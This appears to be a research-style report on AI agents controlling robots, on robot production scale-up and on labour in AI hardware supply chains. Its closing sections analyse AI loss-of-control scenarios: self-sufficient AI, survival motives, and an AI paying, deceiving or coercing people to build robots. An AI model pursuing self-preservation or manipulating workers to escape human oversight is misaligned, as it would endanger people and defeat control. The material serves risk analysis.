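On a real four-legged robot, the models often got the positions of objects wrong, and none could guide it round a loop of office corridors. Claude Opus 4.6 treated a small bin as out of the way, and the robot walked into it, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the target table's reflection in a glass door, sending the robot towards the door until somebody stopped it.

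### Rewards and programs written by AI

A general model can also help train a robot without controlling its movements. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simulator's code and a task description, and it wrote a batch of reward functions. The software trained a policy with each one and returned the training statistics to GPT-4, which wrote an improved batch. On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, the resulting policies did better than those trained with rewards written by human experts. A successor, *DrEureka* (2024), also used the model to set how the simulated physics varied, and the resulting policy enabled a real robot dog to walk on a yoga ball.

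Eureka needs an accurate simulator and a program that can measure success, so it helps more with walking than with folding shirts.

Berman and colleagues gave their models a broader task, designing the policy network and training schedule as well as the reward. Given four hours and a GPU, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies for legged robots, but the humanoid never got up. On simple problems such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did better by writing a control program than by training a policy.

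More recent coding agents have written programs for handling objects. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites one that used Claude Fable to write a controller for pushing a T-shaped block into place without demonstrations. Another wrote programs that used force feedback for tasks with a lot of contact. Such programs can react much faster than the model that wrote them. But some of these systems receive exact information from the simulator, which makes the task much easier than working from camera images.

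### What the newest models can do

Results for robot arms improved sharply with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) connected ordinary coding agents to an arm through a screen showing a virtual gripper over the real scene. The agent moves the virtual gripper, checks the result and corrects it as often as necessary. The real gripper moves to that position only after the agent has finished correcting it, and the agent looks again before planning the next movement.

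The agents had no robot training, and each model made 60 attempts across six simulated tasks. Two OpenAI models succeeded in 38% and 73% of their attempts, and a third, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all of them. Three Anthropic models succeeded in 43%, 65% and 85%. The hardest task was to balance two blocks side by side on a third, with a margin of error of only about 8 millimetres. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at this task, and no other model succeeded in more than four.

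Without the virtual gripper, Astra still succeeded in 93% of attempts, while the other models did poorly. This is good evidence that a new general model can make an existing robot more capable immediately. On a real wheeled robot, Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at five tasks, including folding a towel, pulling a lamp chain, and taking a wipe from its container to clean a table.

A wider test gave less impressive results. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 182 manipulation tasks from established benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8% of them, Gemini 4 Argon 44.0% and GPT-6 Astra 41.8%. Each model tried each task only once, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance. The agents often completed the first steps and then lost hold of the object, or stopped before finishing the task. Hu and colleagues'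 six tasks were probably too few to show how often these failures happen.

The models that were better at planning weren't necessarily better at handling objects either. In the same study, Opus 5.5 completed 48% of the planning tasks and Astra completed 80%.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined individual movements by GPT-6 Astra across 12 sets of manipulation tasks. Half of Astra's successful attempts included at least one failed movement that it later corrected. This ability to correct mistakes is an important advantage over policies that only copy people. Astra almost never acted on the wrong object. It most often failed at grasping, and three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. Astra recovered from most failed grasps but from only about a third of alignment errors, such as a plug slightly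 out of line with its socket.

Astra also judged its own movements in this study. When people independently labelled 400 movements, they agreed with Astra about success or failure 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% only after they saw Astra's explanations and reconsidered the cases where they differed. The broad pattern is believable, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### A leaderboard led by a language-model agent

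NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard compares specialised robot models and language-model agents on the same 120 simulated tasks. A language-model agent called AMP1 led in June 2026 and was still first in November. It succeeded in 86.0% of 3,000 attempts. The runner-up, also a language-model agent, scored 57.1%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a robot foundation model from 2025, scored 28.0%.

RoboLab's tasks mainly involve picking things up and putting them in the right place, though some involve stacking objects or turning them round. They test whether a robot can follow instructions about colours, sizes, numbers and positions, which suits general models because they are good at interpreting instructions. But understanding language can't be AMP1's only advantage, because it succeeded in 89% of attempts in the category that includes stacking and turning.

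The comparison isn't entirely fair to robot foundation models. The leaderboard includes no Physical Intelligence model newer than π0.5, and AMP1 appears to receive depth measurements that π0.5 does not. Depth measurements alone don't explain the difference, since other systems that receive them scored between 28% and 42%. NVIDIA lists no size for AMP1 and doesn't explain how it works, so we can't tell how much of its success comes from a frontier model and how much from added tools.

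NVIDIA reports that a policy's rank on RoboLab correlates strongly with its rank on RoboArena, which uses real robots. The best systems in the simulator are therefore more likely to be the best in reality, but AMP1 wouldn't necessarily succeed 86% of the time with real objects.

### From a slow model to a fast robot

A model that takes several seconds to choose each movement is of limited use in a factory. Hu and colleagues say their system can't do anything that requires quick reactions, such as catching a ball. Most successful attempts in their tests cost a few dollars in model fees, while paying a person to open a drawer would cost a few cents. The slow model would be more valuable if it could be used to train a small, fast policy.

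Aarya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAPEX*, tried this by having GPT-6 Astra record demonstrations in place of a human operator. They tested it on 18 simulated kitchen tasks with 20 starting positions each. When the model chose one movement at a time, it succeeded in only 12.5% of the 360 attempts. The cost of a successful demonstration is

average cost of an attempt / success rate

so attempts costing $1.14 each produced demonstrations costing about $9.

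The researchers then let the model plan several movements at once and estimate the chance that each would work. It was overconfident, estimating 94% on average when only 70% of the movements reached their targets. The software corrected these estimates using the results of earlier attempts, carried out the plan until the corrected chance fell below 50%, and then had the model make a new one. It also showed the model up to two of its previous successes at the same task. The success rate rose to 53.6% and the cost of a demonstration fell to $1.83. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in only 5 of 350 attempts with the same method, so the result depended on a very capable general model.

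Aarya and colleagues also trained small policies on equal numbers of demonstrations from Astra and from people. After the standard amount of training, the policies trained on Astra's demonstrations succeeded in 28 to 55% of attempts, depending on the type of policy, and those trained on people's demonstrations succeeded in 35 to 61%. Longer training nearly closed the gap for policies trained from scratch. These averages cover only six tasks, which the researchers chose because Astra had done well on them. On a real robot arm, the policies trained on Astra's demonstrations succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts and those trained on people's in 9 of 60, but these were too few attempts to show a difference.

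This is the best evidence so far that a frontier model could get around the shortage of robot data, but doing so isn't yet cheap. In simulation, Astra needed 6.6 minutes per successful demonstration, or about nine an hour, at roughly $17 an hour in fees. That is close to an American manual worker's hourly wage, but a practised operator could probably record many more demonstrations in that time. However, a company could run thousands of copies at once without hiring anyone, and the price should fall as models become cheaper.

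Demonstrations from a general model can't teach a skill the model lacks, so they would be least useful for the precise movements that Astra still gets wrong. Reinforcement learning might help with those. The robot that practised plugging in an Ethernet cable became faster than its human teachers, and a slow general model could supply the first clumsy successes for this kind of practice. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model could also reset the objects between attempts. In Aarya and colleagues' experiments on real robots, people still had to reset the objects and judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

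## How fast robots could be built and put to work for AI

Even if a general model became good at operating robots, manufacturers would still have to build each robot from motors, gearboxes and sensors. The robots would speed up AI development only if they did work that AI developers need more of, such as building chip plants or assembling servers.

### How many robots companies make

Epoch AI followed its review of robot skills with *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). It estimated how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025 and how fast production had doubled since 2022.

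| Kind of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production grew fastest, but that trend is the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are a poor guide to how many robots companies would buy for work. Continuing the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids, a projection Denain and Rivière consider far more speculative than their others. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more because customers use those for inspection and security, and Chinese makers have cut the price of the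 cheapest to about $1,600.

Having robots build robots isn't enough to produce rapid growth if customers don't want many more of them. R&D World describes a factory owned by the Japanese company Fanuc where about 50 robots have built more robots around the clock since 2001. They can work unsupervised for up to 30 days, yet world production of robot arms still takes eight years to double.

### The count for 2026

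Humanoid production has kept growing at close to the earlier rate. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). At that rate, shipments double every six months or slightly longer.

A second firm, Counterpoint Research (2026), estimated that more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports the firm's newest figures, which add more than 16,000 in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of over 38,000. If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the total for the year will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025.

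Counts of humanoid robots depend on what people call a humanoid. 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted over 40,000 from China alone in the first half of the year, nearly twice Counterpoint's figure for the whole world. Part of the gap may come from whether robots on wheels are included. Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) reports that Unitree, which makes robots with legs, objects to its rival AGIBOT counting robots with a human-looking torso on a wheeled base. Comparing one firm's figures over time is therefore safer than comparing figures from different firms.

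Few of these robots do factory work. By Counterpoint's count, 33.6% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, 27% into research and recording training data, and 19% into guiding visitors and customers. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, together about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial", but that category could well include robots hired to dance at trade fairs. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public places, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether the robots were useful.

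The forecasters don't expect the present pace to last. Smart Analytics Global predicts around 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and half a million a year by 2030, a doubling about every 16 months. According to Fortune (2026), the research firm Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s. These forecasts assume that the market develops gradually, so they don't apply if a new model suddenly makes robots useful for most manual work.

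### What war production suggests

Denain and Rivière looked for past cases in which demand for a complicated product suddenly jumped. For each case, they compared how much production grew in a year before and after the jump. The last column shows the growth after the jump divided by the growth before it.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
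| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

The study uses a speed-up factor of 1.4 to 2.2 for robot production. Production of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2- to 5.1-fold growth, so production would double every five to seven months instead of every ten, though the study gives five to eight. Production of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

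This range excludes the fastest and slowest cases. Synthetic rubber production grew so quickly because it started from almost nothing, and even with heavy government funding the industry took four years to build. Small drones are also unusual because Ukrainian production began in workshops, without a factory, and still reached more than two million a year.

The comparison with wartime production could be wrong in either direction. A robot that could replace a large part of manual labour would be worth far more to its makers than a tank was, so companies might spend more and solve problems faster. But a robot company can't order a car company to make robots, the way a wartime government can order it to make aircraft.

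### Factories

New robots need new factories, whose machines must be installed and tested before production can start. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took eight months from the start of construction to the first trial cars. Denain and Rivière think robot factories in China could take six to nine months with no limit on spending, although ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

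Denain and Rivière base their estimate of how much factory space the world would need on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory (about 6,500 square metres) where Agility Robotics makes its humanoid, Digit. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year, but they assume the factory could make 6,000, or 0.09 per square foot, which is close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, as much as 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

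RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so this estimate depends on a target that Agility is far from reaching. The staffing figure may also be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same number of workers per square foot, factories making ten million robots a year would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot. But even 800,000 workers would be manageable for the world's manufacturers, so a labour shortage probably wouldn't stop robot production from growing.

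### Gearboxes

A shortage of parts could limit production sooner. To find the limit that each part sets, Denain and Rivière divide the number the world makes in a year by the number that goes into one robot:

robots per year = yearly output of the part / parts per robot

Most robot parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. High-precision gearboxes, or reducers, are the scarcest part. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40, one at each major joint, and manufacturers make far fewer of them than cameras.

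| Type of gearbox | Made each year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids possible each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry a heavy load, such as the thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The supplies of two different gearboxes therefore each limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that no gearboxes go to other machines. The next limit is 1.25 million humanoids a year, set by the supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors, though the public data on these parts are poor and the true figure is probably higher.

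Counterpoint's third-quarter figure amounts to about 64,000 humanoids a year. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach 500,000 a year in early 2028. Gearbox makers have time to expand before then, and they don't face the same difficulties as chip makers, because gearboxes have to be accurate to micrometres, not nanometres, and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily and accepting lower profits. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand. If demand did jump, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

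Robots with better hands would need more gearboxes. These calculations are based on a fairly cheap humanoid with simple hands. If most companies copied Tesla, which puts many small motors in each hand, demand for gearboxes could triple or more. But in experiments, Physical Intelligence's robots turned keys with simple grippers, which suggests that many jobs won't need complex hands.

### Possible production in 2030

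Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where robots become very useful at the end of 2027 and demand jumps. The table shows the yearly production rate the world could then reach by the end of 2030.

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go unusually well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | More than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
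| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime comparison alone gives 10 to 30 million humanoids. The estimate in the table is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of fast production. Drone makers could increase production sooner, since they depend less on specialized factories.

Even the lowest range is slightly less certain than "clearly achievable" suggests, because four times the present supply of planetary gearboxes would be enough for two million humanoids, not three million. The scenario's starting point of about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 still looks realistic. If production doubled every nine months from its rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach roughly 230,000 a year by then.

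The study assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion, without robots helping to build factories or AI managing construction better than people can. Denain and Rivière think robots building robots would shorten these times, but only after the first few waves of production. Davidson and Hadshar assume plenty of AI labour from the start, so the study's figures don't test their theoretical doubling times. The figures are better evidence about the start of the expansion, when people have to build the first factories and gearbox plants with the workers and machines available now.

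Ten million humanoids a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work, but they could be plenty for a single industry. AI companies could probably outbid other buyers.

### Chip plants

Making circuits on silicon wafers, the front end of chip production, is already one of the most automated kinds of manufacturing. R&D World notes that full automation is the norm there. Machines process the wafers and carry them between steps, so a humanoid robot that could carry wafers would replace almost no workers.

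This helps answer how much work in chip factories is still manual, a question Cotra and Lee left open in their debate. If machines already do the routine production, the remaining work is mostly the kind Lee had in mind, such as repairing equipment and solving unexpected problems. People also build the plants and install the machines. General-purpose robots might eventually do all of this, but today's robots lack the dexterity and judgement these jobs require.

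A company that can arrange a whole factory around its machines also has little reason to choose humanoid robots. R&D World makes this case against humanoids in general, citing Fanuc's factory and Amazon's million warehouse robots. Chip makers are extending their automation mainly with software. In October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that TSMC, Foxconn and other manufacturers were building detailed simulations of their factories. These simulations can help engineers plan a factory, but they can't install or repair equipment.

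### Assembling AI servers

Robots could also help after the chips leave the plant. Factory workers have to fit the chips into servers and the servers into racks, along with power connections, cooling and cables. In NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*, chief executive Jensen Huang says one such system weighs two tons, costs $4 million and has 1.5 million parts.

The best published results come from NVIDIA and Foxconn (Hon Hai), which has more than 40% of the world market for AI servers. They trained robots to assemble test trays that engineers use to check a GB300 computing system before it goes to a customer. Both companies said in October 2026 that the robots had improved the success rates of critical steps, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026).

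One task was to pick up a metal bar that distributes power, position it and screw it down at 16 points. The other was to plug in four cables of two sizes, which leaves very little room for error. According to 世界新聞網's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光*, these were among the slowest and most complicated steps, and earlier factory automation couldn't do them without people. The engineers gave the robots 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part, force sensors, and a vision model that finds small connectors among shiny surfaces.

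According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, the robots installed the power bar successfully more than 95% of the time and took 160 seconds, while the companies wanted 99.5% and 124 seconds. The robots plugged in cables successfully 90 to 95% of the time. Each cable took about 40 seconds, so four took about 160, more than twice the target of 72. If the success rate applies to each cable separately, the robots would plug in all four correctly in only 66 to 81% of trays.

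NVIDIA acknowledged that the system isn't ready for widespread use, partly because the robot arms don't yet coordinate well when they plug in connectors. The whole process took up to twice as long as it takes a skilled worker. Test trays are still a sensible place to begin, because factories make few of them and the design changes often, so a fixed production line wouldn't pay for itself. If flexible robots became reliable enough for this job, manufacturers could adapt them to each new generation of servers.

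世界新聞網 also reports that Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys assembled NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks on a "100% automated" line. Full automation would be surprising, given how much trouble robots had with the previous generation's cables. The newer racks may be easier for machines to assemble, or the phrase may cover only part of the work.

### Humanoids on the server line

Humanoids have played a smaller part in this so far. In 2025, NVIDIA and Foxconn were discussing whether to use them at a new server factory in Houston, according to Tom's Hardware. Foxconn was developing one robot with legs and another on wheels. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA* describes the factory as a test of how humanoids could fit into real assembly work, a more modest aim than the headline suggests.

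In March 2026, the start-up Skild AI announced that its general-purpose robot model would run robots on Foxconn's Houston lines, where workers build racks of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*, in The Indian Express, reports that the companies called this an early commercial use. They gave no success rates. The model is meant for many kinds of industrial robot, not only humanoids.

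NVIDIA's *Taiwan's Industry Titans Turbocharge World's AI Infrastructure Buildout With NVIDIA* mentions wheeled humanoids that pick up parts, use two arms together and tighten screws at one Taiwanese manufacturer. Without output figures, readers can't tell whether these robots save any labour. The work with test trays is more informative because NVIDIA published the targets its robots missed.

### Building data centres

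Construction sites are much harder for robots than factories because the surroundings change every day. Robots are gaining some of the necessary skills. For example, the wheel loader that Physical Intelligence showed in Utah did the sort of earthmoving that any large building needs. But a data centre also needs people to lay pipes, pull cables and connect electrical equipment in awkward places.

One way around this is to move work off the site. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced that Foxconn would build containerised data-centre modules in Houston, and would assemble and test the equipment before it leaves the factory. The first deliveries should come in early 2027, according to 财联社's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026). The plan has only been announced, and it doesn't depend on robots. But moving work into factories could make robots more useful, because they can repeat the same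 job there with fewer surprises than on a building site.

Power plants and electricity lines would benefit less from this approach. Manufacturers can build batteries, solar panels and generators in factories, but somebody still has to prepare the land, install the equipment and connect it to the grid.

### Whether labour is what limits AI hardware

The amount of AI hardware has grown quickly without much help from capable robots. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million NVIDIA H100s, a widely used model. The total had roughly tripled in a year. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar bought more computation.

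The leading developers' computing power grew faster than the world's total because they took a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share was 20%, and their computing power kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

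At that point they couldn't grow much faster than the world's production of chips. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and three more doublings would take it to $8 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

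For now, a developer that wants more chips can raise money and buy chips that would otherwise go to someone else. Later, the world would have to make more chips, servers and power equipment, and a shortage of workers could become important. Robots could make the most difference to AI at that point. The timing might fit Denain and Rivière's scenario, in which companies make millions of humanoids a year by 2030. But that scenario requires robots to become useful for most manual work by the end of 2027, and nothing in the server-assembly results suggests that they are that close.

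There is some evidence that labour shortages already affect the building of AI infrastructure. In October 2025, NVIDIA gave them as one reason for its factory projects. Deepu Talla, who runs its robotics business, told Reuters that American factories need to be more autonomous if NVIDIA is to build half a trillion dollars' worth of infrastructure in the United States. The companies making this argument also sell robots, chips for robots or software to train them, so they have a commercial interest in it. The argument also mainly concerns American factories. A shortage of workers in Texas can move production to Taiwan or Mexico without reducing the world's supply of servers.

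Other evidence suggests that labour isn't the tightest limit. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. ABC News' *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing jobs* (2026) describes a factory in Sherman, Texas, that will make material for the lasers that carry data between AI chips. Such a factory needs skilled workers, but its owner, Coherent, expects it to create only 1,000 jobs, including construction work.

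Chip buyers also complain about shortages of memory chips, and data-centre developers about shortages of electric power. Robots would do little to ease the memory shortage in the short term, because memory chips, like processors, are made in highly automated plants, and building more plants and the machines inside them takes years. Robots could help to build power plants and transmission lines, but permits and local opposition would still cause delays. So far the largest developers have found the power they need. The data centres that OpenAI uses grew from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9 in 2025, and the company expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027.

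Labour therefore seems to affect where companies build AI hardware more than how much of it the world can make. This could change if chip production had to grow much faster, because the industry would need far more people who can build plants and repair the machines in them.

### Automated experiments on robot learning

Robots could also affect AI by running experiments. NVIDIA has developed ENPIRE, a software framework that lets AI coding agents plan experiments on robot learning and run them on real robots. Tom's Hardware describes its four parts:

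- The environment module resets the scene after each attempt and checks whether the robot succeeded.
- The policy improvement module starts a new round of training.
- The rollout module tests the resulting policy on one or more robots.
- The evolution module lets coding agents study the results, read research papers, and change the training software before the next round.

The robots learned precise tasks such as installing a graphics card in a motherboard. The first module may be the most important, because resets and other overhead took up most of the training time in Xu and colleagues' cable experiment. Automatic resets and scoring let robots practise all night.

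According to TweakTown, one agent needed almost five hours to solve a task, and eight agents working in parallel needed about two, a speedup of only about two and a half times. This would fit a task in which roughly 30% of the work had to happen in sequence. Even an unlimited number of agents would then need about an hour and a half. The agents also spent time reading each other's records and coordinating, so adding more might help even less. All these results come from NVIDIA's own laboratory.

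ENPIRE is directly relevant to the pace of robot learning because it automates part of a roboticist's job, but it doesn't make frontier models more capable or produce more chips. A laboratory that developed better materials for chips would matter more for AI development, though its discoveries would take months or years of factory work to reach a data centre. In ENPIRE, AI helped robotics research rather than the reverse, and with larger teams of agents, the robots often stood idle until the AI models finished computing.

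## AI that no longer needs human workers

AI depends on people to repair chip-making machines and plug in server cables, which limits how fast it can grow. This dependence may also limit how much harm AI can do, because a system that attacked people would be attacking the workforce that keeps its computers running, unless robots could already do that work.

This is why robots matter to the risk that people lose control of AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. Human extinction would be the worst of these consequences, and the one for which robots matter most.

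### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and their machines that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To keep running without human workers, a population of AI systems would first need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power stations and buildings that its computers rely on. The population could grow at first by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that it would need new chips, so robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits on them. To last for centuries, the population would also have to find new materials and sources of energy when the old ones ran out, and survive events such as geomagnetic storms.

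AI that could do all this wouldn't be self-sufficient until it was actually doing enough of the work. If the people running the power stations suddenly died, the AI could lose power before it had built robots to replace them. Cotra doubts that the delay between AI being able to do the work and doing it would last more than about two years, because AI companies are keen to automate and could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. That may be true of data centres, but the supply chain also includes mines and electricity grids, which could take longer to adapt.

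### How dependence could restrain AI

Some warnings about AI describe a sudden attack that kills everyone on Earth. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that such an attack would also destroy the AI system, because people run the power plants and make the chips it depends on, and other organisations have found it hard to copy their expertise.

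*Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI, gives a stronger version of this view from one sceptic. The sceptic expects superintelligence to arrive before machines that can survive without people, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a team that looked for ways AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he concludes that an AI system would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to carry on without people. It would need to carry on without them because the first attack would leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave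 more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

Human labour is a reliable restraint only if all of the following are true:

- AI would stop working soon after the people who maintain it had gone.
- The AI system would act to protect its own survival, and would know that it depended on people.
- It couldn't get enough people to go on working for it against their own interests.
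- Nothing except capable robots could replace the workers.

### Whether AI would stop without people

Most power stations need fuel and repairs, so a large electricity grid would probably fail within days or weeks of losing its workers. Data centres would then lose their main source of power.

An AI system might not need a whole power grid, though. A few computers with solar panels could operate robots that collected more chips and panels from empty buildings. The robots could postpone building chip factories, since companies have already sold millions of AI chips. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed every year, half would still work after about six and a half years. Before the rest failed, the robots would have to make new robots and eventually new chips.

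Today's robots couldn't replace the human workers AI depends on. They still have trouble plugging in server cables, even in a factory where engineers have arranged the work for them. But this dependence could become a weaker restraint on AI before AI can run its whole supply chain. An AI system would need only enough robots to survive and good reason to expect that it could work out the rest in time.

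### Whether AI would protect its own survival

An AI system can pursue most long-term goals only while it keeps running, so it would have a reason to protect its power supply. But somebody could build a system to cause as much destruction as possible, or a system could have a goal that attacking people would itself fulfil. The AI Impacts essay acknowledges this, noting that some people commit murder-suicide, but suggests that such systems may be less of a problem than intelligent beings that kill to gain power.

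An AI system could also misjudge how much it depends on people. GPT-6 Astra was overconfident even about its own movements in a simulated kitchen, and an AI system would find it much harder to judge in advance whether it could run a power grid.

An AI system that ignored or misjudged its own survival could attack before capable robots exist. Such an attack would be less likely to kill everyone, because the system couldn't pursue survivors once its electricity failed. An exception might be one of Vermeer's scenarios, in which an AI releases industrial gases that warm the atmosphere far more than carbon dioxide and stay there for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons could make Earth uninhabitable and would keep warming it after the AI had stopped. But making that much would take a large chemical industry, which would need human workers until robots could run it.

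### Working through people

The need for human workers restrains AI only if people refuse to do harmful work, and an AI system could pay, deceive or threaten them into doing it. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* mentions people who came to believe that an AI system was sentient, grew attached to it, and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. A reader commenting on an earlier Understanding AI article pointed out that an AI system could earn money in remote jobs and then hire people in cities it could never visit.

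In the same discussion, a commenter who appears to be the journalist Timothy B. Lee considers what a hostile AI system could do with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. He argues that a factory for killer robots would need permits in most rich countries, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Some of the staff would realise what they were building and report it. Small hidden workshops could make light weapons, but not the heavy equipment for a global war. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that people would see an ordinary robot build-up and attack it before it was complete.

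This is a good objection to the idea of a secret robot army, but it is weaker when the work looks ordinary. Companies build data centres openly, and the builders don't need to know what software will run there. If people trusted an AI system, it could ask them to build robots too, and they would have commercial reasons to agree.

Cotra accepts that AI could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She claims that AI would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last person, or it would destroy itself too. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* overstates her claim by reporting that she thinks any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency. People could therefore lose control well before robots can replace human workers, even if extinction could not happen that early.

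### How many people AI needs

Full self-sufficiency is an extreme milestone, and the restraint that comes from needing human workers could become much weaker before AI reaches it. In a debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI systems running, counting the whole supply chain. Nobody has published a careful count, and she would like researchers to make one and track how it changes.

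The number of human workers AI needs matters because a small group is easier to control than a large one. Suppose AI needs 30 million people today. At $40,000 each, their wages would total $1.2 trillion a year, and forcing them to work would be like governing a country. If AI needed only 3,000 people, their wages would total $120 million a year. A few thousand willing helpers or prisoners might be enough to keep the AI running after an attack on everyone else.

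It also matters how easily AI could replace these people. If the last 3,000 were experts who alone knew how to repair certain machines, a few of them could stop the whole system by refusing to work. If they were labourers following instructions, the AI could replace anyone who refused. Lee agrees that AI could one day run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did what it told them. He thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything people can, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Davidson and Hadshar expect similar technology to be used first to make ordinary workers more productive, so nobody would have to introduce it for a hostile purpose.

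Lee doubts that such a society could manage with a few thousand people, because the jobs robots can't finish arise in many different places. He suggests it would need tens of millions, though he is unsure of the figure.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree about the date

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

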